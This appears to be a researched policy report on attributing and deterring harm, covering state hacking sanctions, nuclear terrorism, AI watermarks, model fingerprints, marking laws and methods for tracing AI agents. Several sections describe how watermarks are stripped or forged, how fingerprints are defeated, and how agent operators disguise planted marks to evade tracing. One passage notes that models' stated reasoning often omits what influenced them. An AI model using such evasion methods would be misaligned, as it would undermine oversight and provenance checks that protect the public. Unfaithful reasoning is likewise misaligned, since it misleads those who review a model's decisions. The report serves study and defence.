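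### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

American agencies have also publicly accused China of two large intrusions into US networks, known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The Volt Typhoon hackers got into communications, transport, energy and water systems. Malik and colleagues note that the hackers avoided leaving distinctive traces by using software already on their victims' computers. The US government still attributed the campaign to China.

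Analysts disagree about what the intrusions were for. The Stimson Center classes Salt Typhoon as espionage and Volt Typhoon as potential sabotage. Hurel and Mott treat both as pre-positioning, which means gaining access now to cause damage later. The distinction matters because governments tolerate spying more readily than preparations for sabotage. But a hacker inside a power company's network may be able to do either, and the company can't tell from the intrusion alone which the hacker's government intends.

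Exposure may not even harm a state that is pre-positioning. The state loses some access when the victim finds and removes the hackers. But the discovery also shows what they could have done, which may make the victim's government more cautious in a crisis. The Stimson Center describes pre-positioning as an implicit threat, and Hurel and Mott think public shaming might further embolden the state responsible. They add that international law does not clearly forbid pre-positioning, and that the United States has reportedly placed its own tools in Russia's power grid. This makes it harder for American officials to argue for a rule against it.

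OODA Loop cites Volt Typhoon as evidence that naming state hackers has lost its effect, and quotes the security scholar James Lewis: "You know it's them, and they know you're not going to do anything". Hurel and Mott argue that a public accusation may affect another country's policy the first time, but less so when governments make such accusations often.

### European sanctions

European governments have become more willing to publicly blame and sanction state hackers. France publicly blamed the GRU for cyberattacks for the first time in April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*. In March 2026 the EU sanctioned two people and three entities, including companies in China and Iran. It later extended its sanctions regime to May 2027 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The UK and the EU announced their first joint package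 of cyber sanctions in July 2026. The UK's part covered 24 people and entities, including senior GRU leaders (Willkie, *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks*, 2026).

An intelligence officer with no savings or holiday plans in Europe may hardly notice being sanctioned. Sanctions can do more harm to the companies that supply him with servers, software or money transfers, because those companies often have foreign customers and suppliers. Gonzalo Saiz of RUSI, quoted in Computer Weekly, expects sanctions to complicate hacking and raise its cost but not to deter all of it. There is little evidence that EU sanctions have caused major financial disruption. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the lack of evidence partly to poor monitoring, so the sanctions may have had unrecorded effects.

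Sanctions are also rare compared with attacks. Rusinova and Martynova count at least 20 episodes of sanctions between January 2015 and August 2022, which is fewer than three a year. About 88 operations by one state against another were reported in 2020 alone. If each episode was a response to one operation, and 2020 was a typical year, only about 3% of operations would have led to sanctions. The share is probably higher for destructive attacks, because most of the 88 were espionage, which governments rarely punish with sanctions.

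### Measuring what happens after exposure

Researchers have more often catalogued charges and sanctions than measured their effects. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) reviewed 24 public cases against foreign hackers, and Machtiger analysed every US indictment of state hackers then public. These studies help explain how prosecutors use indictments, but counting indictments cannot show whether hackers attacked less afterwards.

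*Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring an effect. It examines indicators of compromise (IOCs), the technical signs of an attack that security companies publish, such as the addresses of hackers' servers. Some American officials argue that publication imposes a cost on hackers by forcing them to replace their servers and tools. Bouwman and colleagues searched a year of traffic records from government networks for indicators from two leading companies, covering up to 150 days before and after publication.

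If publication drives hackers away, sightings should become rarer afterwards. The chance of sighting the same indicator on a given day did fall, but only by 3.2 percentage points. For 81% of the indicators that appeared in the traffic at all, hackers had already stopped using the server or tool by the time of publication. Publishing those indicators didn't force hackers to replace anything they were still using, although the prospect of exposure may have been why they moved on so quickly.

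This study measured the publication of technical details, not accusations by governments, but the same problem would affect research on both. For one of the two companies, publication came about 30 days after the hackers' activity had peaked, so a simple comparison of activity before and after publication would show a fall even if publication had no effect. Governments may also name a group just after an unusually large campaign, when activity is likely to fall anyway.

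Annual totals are even harder to interpret. Rottinger and colleagues counted 179 politically relevant operations against targets in the EU in 2025, down 15% from 211 in 2024. Operations in the rest of the world fell by 18%, so the EU decline is hard to credit to Europe's new willingness to accuse and punish. The number of EU targets affected rose from 357 to 388 because single operations hit more organisations. The share of Russian operations that included some disruption also rose, from 55% to 69%.

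A better test would compare hacking groups that governments have named with similar groups they have identified but not yet named. Intelligence agencies and large security companies probably have enough data for this, though the agencies might not want to reveal which groups they can follow. For now, most of the evidence comes from interviews and case studies. Bouwman and colleagues cite a report by Columbia University students which found that none of the groups studied had stopped operating after public disclosures, although some may have become more sophisticated.

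### Other reasons to name the attacker

Naming a state may be worthwhile even if it does not deter that state. One argument is that repeated accusations help establish which acts are unacceptable. *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that these accusations can contribute to customary international law, which develops through what states do and accept as law. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* argues that the agreement among UN members not to attack critical infrastructure in peacetime depends on someone identifying violations and holding the culprits accountable. If governments stayed silent whenever an attacker was too powerful to punish, other states might reasonably conclude that the rule had lapsed.

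But an accusation can support a rule only if it says which rule was broken. The Stimson Center observes that governments often condemn an attack without stating which law or norm it violated. The accused state then learns that the accuser disapproves, but not whether it objects to all spying, to spying on power companies, or only to cutting off the power.

Public attribution also makes joint action easier. Allies need a shared account of what happened before they can impose sanctions together, and OODA Loop suggests that naming a culprit can win over countries that suffer similar attacks. This could eventually increase the penalty, because a travel ban by thirty countries, unlike a ban by one, rules out most of the places an officer might want to visit.

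Third, naming hackers helps defenders. CFR gives the example of an American disclosure about a GRU program that infects Linux computers. The technical analysis helped companies protect themselves and forced the hackers to develop countermeasures. Companies could have used most of that analysis without knowing who wrote the program. Knowing who wrote it mainly helps them judge whether they are likely targets. An electricity company in Ukraine or Poland, for example, has more reason to act quickly if the program belongs to Sandworm than if it belongs to a gang that steals credit cards.

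*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* argues that, despite these benefits, more public attribution is not always better, because it carries risks that governments often misunderstand. It recommends deciding case by case, but with a consistent goal. A government that wants to warn defenders should publish quickly and include technical details, while one that wants joint sanctions may have to wait for its allies.

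### Whether anyone can deter spying

Some scholars doubt that governments can deter state hacking at all. According to Hurel and Mott, these sceptics regard most of it as intelligence work rather than warfare. In their view, each intrusion is too minor to justify military retaliation, and nearly every capable state carries out similar ones. The Stimson Center adds that governments avoid harsh penalties for espionage because they don't want to face the same penalties for their own. If so, better attribution would change little, since the victim often already knows who is responsible.

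American policy has moved somewhat towards this position. At a NATO conference in May 2025, Emily Goldman of the National Security Agency argued for constraining opponents before they act instead of responding to their last move. This idea, which its supporters call persistent engagement, relies on continually disrupting hackers, so it is closer to incapacitation and denial than to punishment. But US officials have not given up on threats. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told senators in 2025 that the country must increase "the cost and risk" for hackers and the states behind them. A draft of the 2026 defence bill, which Siebens and Pytlak cite, would require the defence secretary to develop a strategy to credibly deter cyberattacks, especially on infrastructure the military depends on.

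The RUSI and Stimson studies, both funded by Microsoft, argue that deterrence can work. Siebens and Pytlak want governments to state clearly which acts they will punish, then punish them consistently. Hurel and Mott prefer long campaigns that combine diplomatic, economic and covert measures tailored to the opponent, and they see some value in leaving the exact thresholds vague. Publishing a threshold makes it more credible, but also lets a hostile state know how far it can go without being punished.

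Even if threats do not stop spying, they may help prevent the worst attacks. Hurel and Mott note that no cyberattack has yet amounted to a use of force, and the Stimson Center suggests that the scarcity of very severe attacks may reflect fear of the consequences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly attributes the small number of highly damaging attacks before the widespread use of AI to successful identification, extradition, and pressure from governments such as China's and Russia's on their own hackers to avoid an international crisis. Another explanation is that causing a catastrophe by hacking is difficult, and that a state prepared to start a war has more reliable weapons.

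### Nuclear terrorism

The case for deterrence through attribution is much stronger when the harm is a nuclear explosion. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press examined the fear that a state might secretly give a bomb to a terrorist group, let the group destroy an enemy's city and escape retaliation. The plan would make sense only if the state could expect to remain anonymous.

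Lieber and Press used a decade of data on terrorist attacks to estimate how often investigators identify the group responsible. Investigators usually succeed after attacks that kill many people, and the rate was 97% for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major American ally. Lieber and Press then asked how hard it would be to trace the group to its state sponsor. Few states sponsor terrorism, and few groups have more than one state sponsor. In 2013, by their account, Pakistan was the only sponsor that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them.

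The penalty would also be far larger than anything a government has imposed for hacking. Suppose a leader believed that investigators would identify the group in 97% of cases, but would trace it to the sponsor in only half of those. The sponsor would face a 48.5% chance of an attack that could destroy its government or much of its country. A leader might order a hack despite a 3% chance of sanctions on a few officers, but would have to be desperate to accept those odds. The sponsor would also be within reach, because a state cannot move its territory and cities abroad.

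One objection is that the 97% comes from conventional attacks, often by groups that investigators already knew and that sometimes wanted the credit. The perpetrators of a nuclear attack might have a stronger reason to keep quiet. Another is that the figure shows how often somebody attributed an attack to a group, not how often they were right. Nuclear investigators could at least analyse the debris for clues to where the material came from, but they would need reliable information about each country's material for comparison.

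The threat to retaliate might also be less believable than it sounds. A president who was 80% sure that a state had supplied the bomb would have to consider the 20% chance of killing huge numbers of people in an innocent country. As in the imperfect-attribution game, a second plausible supplier would make this problem worse. But the threat can deter without being certain. The president could also retaliate by invading to remove the regime, as the US did in Afghanistan in 2001. An invasion would be easier to justify on incomplete evidence than a nuclear strike.

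Lieber and Press's argument covers only deliberate transfers, which is its most important limitation. If terrorists steal a weapon, or a disloyal officer sells one, no government has made a decision that the threat of retaliation could have changed. Fear of blame might still help indirectly, by persuading governments to guard their weapons better.

Tracing AI misuse would seldom leave as few suspects as tracing a nuclear bomb. Few states have the material for a bomb, but if an open-weight model helped someone plan a biological attack, the culprit could be anyone who had downloaded it.

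## Tests of watermarks and model fingerprints

AI text, like nuclear debris, contains unintended clues to its origin, such as phrases that a model uses often, but these clues are a poor basis for attribution. OpenAI released a tool for recognising AI text and later withdrew it as unreliable (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025, *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*). A watermark is a clue that the provider adds on purpose, so the detector can look for something specific.

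### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would fit, and watermarks use these choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey".

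In a widely studied method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the process has four steps:

1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The division looks random to anyone without the key, and a different preceding token gives a different division.
2. The software makes the favoured tokens more likely.
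3. The model picks a token at random, as usual.
4. Later, a detector with the same key repeats the division for each token in a text and counts how many were favoured.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are the only candidates for the next word, they are equally likely, and the watermark favours only "overcast". At the strength Aremu and colleagues used to test this method, the probability of "overcast" rises from 50% to about 88%. When the model is almost certain of the next word, the watermark makes hardly any difference.

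Someone who writes without the model uses favoured words only by chance. The detector therefore calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, g is the number of favoured words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary favoured at each step. The expected count in human text is γT, and the square root is the standard deviation, or how much the count normally varies. Suppose a text has 200 words, each treated as one token, half the vocabulary is favoured, and the detector counts 130 favoured words. Then z = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2.

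About 11 of every million human texts of the same length would score that high by chance. A lower threshold would catch more AI text but raise more false alarms.

| Minimum z | Favoured words needed out of 200 | False alarms per million human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | About 23,000 |
| 3 | 122 | About 1,350 |
| 4.24 | 130 | About 11 |
| 5 | 136 | About 0.3 |

These figures treat each word as an independent coin toss, so repeated phrases can make the real rate higher. For the same share of favoured words, a longer text gives a much higher z. If the share is 65%, as in the example, z is 2.1 for a text of 50 words and 8.5 for one of 800.

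Some watermarks don't change the probabilities of a model's next word. Claude's watermark is one of these, a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose between possible next words, such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a key and the last few words. Someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text match it.

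Google DeepMind found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers from its Gemini model, according to Anthropic. This is some evidence against critics' argument that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* cautions that some methods guarantee unchanged quality only for a single response, while most people have longer conversations.

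### Images, audio and signed metadata

Images and recordings contain far more data than a paragraph of text, so they have more room for a hidden signal. Some methods slightly alter the finished pixels or sound wave, while others add the signal earlier. For example, many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, and a method called Tree-Ring hides a pattern in that noise. Its detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the original noise, then looks for the pattern.

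Many AI companies and camera makers use an open standard called C2PA to attach signed notes, known as provenance metadata, to files. Anyone can check the signature to see who issued the note and whether someone has since changed the file. This check should therefore fail after any alteration, whereas a watermark should survive as many alterations as possible.

Provenance metadata can hold more detail than a watermark and doesn't depend on statistics, but it is easy to lose, even by accident when someone converts a file to another format. Most genuine photographs don't have it, and Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that its absence would be suspicious only if they normally did.

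### Identifying the model or the user

Detecting whether a text carries a provider's watermark takes one yes-or-no answer, while identifying which of a million accounts produced it takes about 20. A short text has too few free choices of wording to encode 20 answers reliably.

The same limit applies if the provider gives each account its own key, because the detector then has to try a million keys. At a threshold of 130 favoured words out of 200, a text by someone with no account would match about 11 accounts by chance. Reducing the chance of any false match to one in a million would take a z of about 7, which requires about 550 words at the same watermark strength. Computer code and factual prose would need to be longer, because they leave the model less choice. Susser and colleagues therefore consider personal watermarks much more realistic for video than for text.

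Aremu and colleagues gave each of up to 16 simulated accounts a personal key and tested nine text watermarks and three image watermarks. With every method, someone who held the keys could attribute at least 96% of outputs to the right account. The false-alarm rate was 1% for each key, which is tolerable with 16 accounts. With a million accounts, the same rate would produce about 10,000 false matches for every unrelated text.

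According to Anthropic, neither Claude's watermark nor its key contains any information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. Investigators would need the company's logs to trace a marked text to an account.

### Survival after editing

Editing weakens a text watermark. If someone replaces half the words in the 200-word example, only about half of the new words will be favoured, so the expected number of favoured words falls from 130 to 115 and z falls from 4.2 to 2.1. About 17,000 in a million human texts would score at least that high.

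Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on five texts written by one of Google's open-weight models. The detector recognised four of the originals. Another AI model then paraphrased and summarised each text, and the detector recognised none of the ten new versions. Five texts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the detector was part of a research toolkit, not Google's own service. The originals also scored barely above the threshold (0.527 at best, where 0.52 was needed), so a small drop in score was enough to prevent detection.

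Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, though light editing probably doesn't. It suggests that one could question whether the rewritten text is still AI-generated. That may be fair for an essay, but a fraudulent email does the same harm after it is paraphrased.

Image and audio marks survive ordinary handling better than text marks but have also failed against determined attackers. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner attacked several image watermarks, leaving even the most resistant detectable in only 43% of images. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of interference and found that none survived them all.

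A failure rate measured against skilled attackers is a poor guide to how often marks survive in practice, because many people who misuse AI never try to remove them. Watermarks are most likely to catch careless people, such as a teenager who makes a fake video of a teacher and may not know that the file has a mark, and less likely to catch a professional propagandist, who probably does.

### Forgery

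An attacker can also add a provider's watermark to something the provider's model did not make. A forged watermark could discredit a genuine recording of a politician by making it look synthetic. If watermarks identified accounts, a forged one could also frame an innocent customer.

Most current text watermarks use the same key for generation and detection. Susser and colleagues warn that anyone who has the detector can therefore produce new text with the same mark. Researchers are trying to design watermarks that people can detect without being able to produce them, but theoretical results suggest that such marks would not survive much editing. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* also treats a mark that a detector's owner cannot forge as a goal that no existing method achieves, but conjectures that one is possible.

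Providers can keep the key on their own servers and let people submit files for checking. This is safer, but attackers can still learn something by submitting many files. Restricting access makes this harder but leaves fewer victims able to check a suspicious file. Google offers a public detector for its marks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, as of late 2026 Anthropic opens its text detector only to eligible organisations such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, so a person who receives a suspicious message would need to ask one of them for help.

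### False accusations

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong accusations when people wrote most of the texts. Suppose universities check a million essays, a watermarked model wrote 10,000 of them, and the detector recognises 90% of those. With a detection threshold of z = 4.24, it would flag 9,000 AI essays and about 11 human ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag the same 9,000 AI essays and 9,900 human ones, so just over half of the accused students would be innocent.

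People can also misunderstand an accurate result. Susser and colleagues imagine a professor who learns that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing AI text and concludes too confidently that the student cheated. People can make a similar mistake with a z-score, which measures how unusual a text would be if no watermark were present. The probability that a student cheated also depends on how common cheating is.

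A watermark test can correctly detect AI-generated text and still lead to a false accusation. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark. A student who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it would fail the test even though every idea was her own. Meta had a similar problem with images and changed its labels after photographers and other users complained that genuine pictures with minor AI retouching were labelled as AI-made.

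Quotation can also cause false alarms. The usual guarantee against them covers only text written independently of the watermark's key. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* argues that this guarantee is too narrow, because people now read and reuse AI text all the time. For example, a journalist who quotes a long chatbot answer may cause the detector to flag the whole article.

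### Model fingerprints

When a company claims to have built the chatbot it sells, a fingerprint may show that the chatbot is a modified copy of someone else's model. An investigator who has both models' parameters can compare them directly. In *HuRef* (2024), Boyi Zeng and colleagues treated a model's parameters as one long list of numbers and measured the direction in which the list points. The direction hardly changed when developers trained a finished model further, even on large amounts of new text. Models trained separately from scratch had different directions. When the researchers pushed a model's parameters away from their original direction, the model performed worse.

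Companies usually keep the parameters of their commercial models secret, so outsiders have to identify a model from its answers. In *LLMmap*, Dario Pasquini and colleagues (2025) sent applications a small set of questions and compared the responses with those of known models. Eight questions were enough to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. The method works best if the underlying model is one of the known models.

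Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give an odd reply to a secret question. The fingerprint often survives ordinary further training. But in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues examined ten fingerprinting methods as someone trying to hide a copied model would, and found ways to defeat them while keeping the model useful. As with watermarks, a fingerprint's survival under normal use is poor evidence that it would withstand an attack.

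An accidental fingerprint can be just as revealing as a deliberate one. In 2024, a group that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could read images, and presented it as their own work. Users noticed that its code and structure closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from a Chinese team. The team then showed that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on a collection of bamboo strips, using data that the team had scanned and labelled itself and had not published. The two students apologised, and the model was withdrawn.

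The people behind Llama3-V had public names and reputations, so identifying the model was enough to bring consequences. Fingerprints may similarly deter a company with customers and assets from secretly using another company's model. They are much less useful against someone who uses an open-weight model to write malware at home.

Fingerprints based on parameters also don't detect illicit distillation, where a developer trains a separate model on the outputs of another developer's model. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* suggests that an unforgeable watermark in those outputs would be strong evidence of distillation and might deter it, but offers no data on deterrence.

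### Legal duties

A company that marks its output risks losing customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI reportedly kept watermarks out of ChatGPT in 2024 partly because it feared people would use it less (*AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026). Laws can reduce this risk by requiring all companies to mark their output.

| Law | Applies from | What providers must mark | What the mark must reveal |
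|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Audio, images, video and text | That the content is AI-made or AI-altered |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes | That the content is AI-made, and in file metadata, the provider |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Images, video and audio from systems with over a million monthly users | The provider, the system and the time |

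The later European date comes from a four-month grace period for systems already on the market (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) introduced this period as part of its changes to the AI Act. The grace period has now ended, and providers that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

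The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that providers can follow to meet the duty. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed it by the summer. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark in images, audio, video and documents, on the grounds that no single technique is good enough. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Bontcheva and her colleagues discussed the threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

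Signatories must also offer a free detector, though they may restrict the text detector to verified experts while it remains unreliable. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together, for example through a public signal in the file that shows which provider's detector to use. At present, someone with a suspicious image may have to try one provider's detector after another.

The code does not specify how low the error rates must be. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that providers will have to rely on their own tests until common benchmarks exist, and that much depends on how authorities judge compliance. Nemecek and colleagues warned a year earlier that without shared tests, companies could adopt weak watermarks and still appear to comply. They quote California's requirement that a mark be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult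 to remove", which also has no numerical threshold.

California's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment postponed it. China's measures require both visible and hidden labels, and forbid people to remove or forge them. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then keep, for at least six months, a record of who received it. This requirement comes closer to tracing individual users than anything in the European code, which makes logging optional, limits it to outputs and rules out any general commitment to keep users' prompts.

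### Forensics, monitoring or surveillance

Some researchers doubt that tracing individual files is the best use for watermarks. Susser and colleagues compare watermarks to wastewater testing, which shows how far a disease has spread without diagnosing anyone. A platform could similarly use watermarks to estimate how much of its content is AI-made without acting on individual posts.

A detector that is too weak to support an accusation can still be good enough to estimate how many posts are marked. Suppose it recognises 60% of marked posts, wrongly flags 1% of the others, and flags 7,000 posts out of 100,000. About 10,200 of the posts must then be marked, because 60% of those plus 1% of the rest comes to 7,000. Around 900 of the flagged posts would be false alarms. Punishing their authors would be unfair, but the estimate already accounts for these errors.

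The estimate covers only models that carry marks. If people who spread propaganda prefer unmarked open-weight models, a platform could measure harmless AI content accurately but miss most of the propaganda. Error rates also vary with the content's length and subject, so a platform would have to measure them on its own material.

Susser and colleagues argue that people have less reason to strip marks when nobody uses the marks to remove or punish individual posts. If so, monitoring and deterrence conflict. Deterrence requires people to expect consequences from a mark, but that expectation also gives them a reason to remove it. A platform that wants accurate statistics may have to promise not to use the marks against its users.

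The third view is that watermarks could become a tool of surveillance. An authority that holds the keys to account-specific marks could keep tracing people. Aremu and colleagues tested whether outsiders without any keys could do so too. They trained a classifier on outputs from 16 accounts with separate keys, then tested whether it could match new outputs to the right account. With 4,000 known examples per account, it did so for 73% of texts and 91% of images, compared with about 6% for guessing. When all accounts shared one key, accuracy fell to roughly chance.

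Few people publish 4,000 AI texts under their own name, and with 100 examples per account, the classifier identified only 11% of texts correctly. The experiment covered just one text method and one image method. When the researchers trained a classifier to recognise a single account, it found all 100 of that account's texts but also wrongly attributed 3.2% of the others to it. At that rate, a search of 1,000 anonymous posts, one of them by the target, would produce about 32 false matches, which might not deter a government looking for a dissident.

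Using one key for everybody removes this risk and is enough to meet the European duty. Metadata raises similar concerns. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, objected that the metadata rules in a draft of the European code had no privacy protection. The final version encourages providers to add details such as the AI system's name without including privacy-sensitive information.

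### Whether marks deter anyone

These tests measured what detectors could recognise, and none measured whether people behave differently because of a mark. Susser and colleagues suggest that watermarks might discourage some harmful uses by making AI content harder to spread, but they give no figures.

OpenAI's reported worry about losing users is the closest thing to evidence of deterrence. It implies that the company expected a watermark to change what people did. But those who would leave might include honest users who disliked having their work labelled, and people with something to hide could switch to another chatbot, which would be displacement.

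A mark that identifies only the model can make an offence easier to notice but doesn't by itself identify the offender. It may do more to reduce the offender's gain than to raise the expected penalty. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-made. If platforms labelled marked videos reliably, a fake would persuade fewer people, and some would-be offenders might not bother to make one. This would be deterrence by denial, which would work even on people no court could reach.

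The European rules have made unmarked commercial services harder to find, which puts people who misuse AI slightly closer to the position of car thieves who could not tell which cars had hidden trackers. The rules also give researchers a chance to measure deterrence. Anthropic applied its marks worldwide, so researchers can't compare Europe with other regions, but it marked new models first and older ones over the following months. Researchers with access to abuse records could check whether misuse fell on each model after Anthropic marked it, and whether it rose on models that were still unmarked.

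## Tests of ways to trace AI agents

An AI agent can do harm without publishing anything that a watermark detector could check. The victim then has evidence of what the agent did and the provider has the account records, but neither can easily connect the two, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. If an agent floods a website with requests, the site's owner doesn't know which provider to contact. Even the right provider may have been running a huge number of sessions at the time, and the owner's complaint doesn't identify which one to look at.

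Investigators can already bridge this gap with platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual cases but argue that it is too slow if agents cause many incidents at once.

### Planting a mark for the provider to find

Their alternative works rather like marked banknotes. It has four steps:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it.
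2. The investigator notes when the agent read it, then sends a description of the content and a narrow time window to each provider that might be running the agent.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A provider that finds matches ranks them and looks up the accounts. It can warn or suspend an account holder, or hand over their details through legal process.

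Planting the content is easy if the agent answers messages, because the investigator can write to it. If the agent only contacts others, the investigator has to guess where it will go next. For example, an agent working through a company's staff list will probably contact the next person on it. A wrong guess produces no match, so it wastes time but doesn't incriminate anyone.

The simplest mark is a code that appears nowhere else, such as an invented reference number in a customer-service message. In the tests, a search of the logs found every code that had reached the model. Some agents summarise a web page before passing it to the model, which can remove the code, but codes in the visible places where they survived best still reached the model more than 60% of the time.

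An operator who wants to stay hidden can filter out anything that looks like a code. Against such an operator, Chocron and colleagues use a combination of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. Each property is common, but few conversations in the same few minutes will have all of them. The investigator picks the combination at random from a long list and keeps it secret from the operator. A list of 30 properties gives 142,506 possible sets of five.

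Chocron and colleagues tested these combinations in synthetic conversations, on real web pages and in hacking exercises built for the study. The table shows the results with five planted properties.

| Setting | Properties the provider must find | Marked cases found | Marked cases found when the operator disguises the properties | Unmarked cases matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
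| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The operator in the fourth column knows the full list of properties but not which five the investigator chose. Disguise worked best in conversations, which are short and show each property in few places. It also made the agent worse at its work. In a test with nine planted properties, disguise removed more than a quarter of the messages' names and numbers, details a scammer would probably need. In a test with seven, the hacking agent solved 9% of its exercises instead of 31%. Chocron and colleagues measured these losses separately from the detection rates in the table, so it is unclear how much performance an operator would have to give up for a given chance of avoiding detection.

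The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be too high. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to analyze, and the study did not compare examples of equal length.

Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions searched, so the computing a provider needs depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of its archive. But the timing test covered only exact codes and at most 13,000 web pages. Finding combinations takes more computing because a classifier has to score every session. Providers already run similar classifiers to catch dangerous requests, which should make this more practical.

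The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own hardware, because no provider has a log to search. It can trace agents that use open-weight models run by a hosting company for its customers. A trace leads only to an account, which may be stolen. The method is therefore most reliable for operators who aren't hiding, such as the owner of a badly configured agent. A determined criminal could switch to running a model at home, but the agent might be less capable.

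### What an agent's own files reveal

Once investigators have found the owner, they may be able to examine the computer that the agent ran on. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) did this with OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run themselves and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. They installed it on a virtual computer, carried out one action at a time, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one to see which files had changed.

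The most useful files were the session transcripts, which contain the user's messages, the agent's replies and every tool the agent used, with the exact instructions and results. Messages from Telegram also include the sender's name and account number, which may help link the agent to a person. Other files hold the agent's long-term memory, its scheduled tasks and its access keys for other services. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so investigators can still read it.

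These files can often show whether the owner asked for a harmful action. The agent may have followed a direct order, interpreted a vague one, or acted on a schedule with no recent request. This matters for the penalty, because an owner who ordered data theft deserves different treatment from one whose agent misunderstood a request to organise files.

OpenClaw also keeps a running log of technical events. If the log shows that the agent used a tool and the transcript doesn't, somebody may have edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old, usually when the program starts, so restarting it can destroy evidence.

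The agent's reasons are harder to recover than its actions. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider sends, but several providers send only a summary. Gruber and Hilgert cite studies in which models' stated reasoning often omitted what had influenced their answers, so even a full record of the reasoning could mislead a court.

If investigators run an agent again and it behaves differently, that doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the evidence. Given the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a list of things to check regularly. Gruber and Hilgert studied only one version of OpenClaw on Linux, and the exact file locations may soon be out of date. But other agents probably vary in the same way, because the variation comes largely from the language model.

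### Logs in the hands of a middleman

Some customers use an agent through a reseller, which may present it as its own product or secretly substitute a cheaper model. The reseller stores the logs because it needs them for billing. In a dispute over whose agent did something, the reseller therefore controls the evidence, and it has a reason to hide the answer. The developer could sign the logs digitally, but the reseller could remove the signature.

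*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes watermarking the agent's behaviour instead. When several actions would be reasonable, a secret key determines which one the agent takes, much as the key for Claude's text watermark determines the choice between words. The key also determines when the agent adds a redundant entry to its log. The pattern of choices survives if the reseller deletes entries, and the pattern of extra entries survives rewording.

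On two standard sets of tasks, marked agents succeeded about as often as unmarked ones. The pattern of choices was still detectable after the researchers deleted 70% of the entries recording the agent's observations. Rewording did not affect the pattern of extra entries. Heavy deletion and rewording together made both patterns undetectable, but Gao and colleagues argue that a reseller who did this would ruin the service it was selling.

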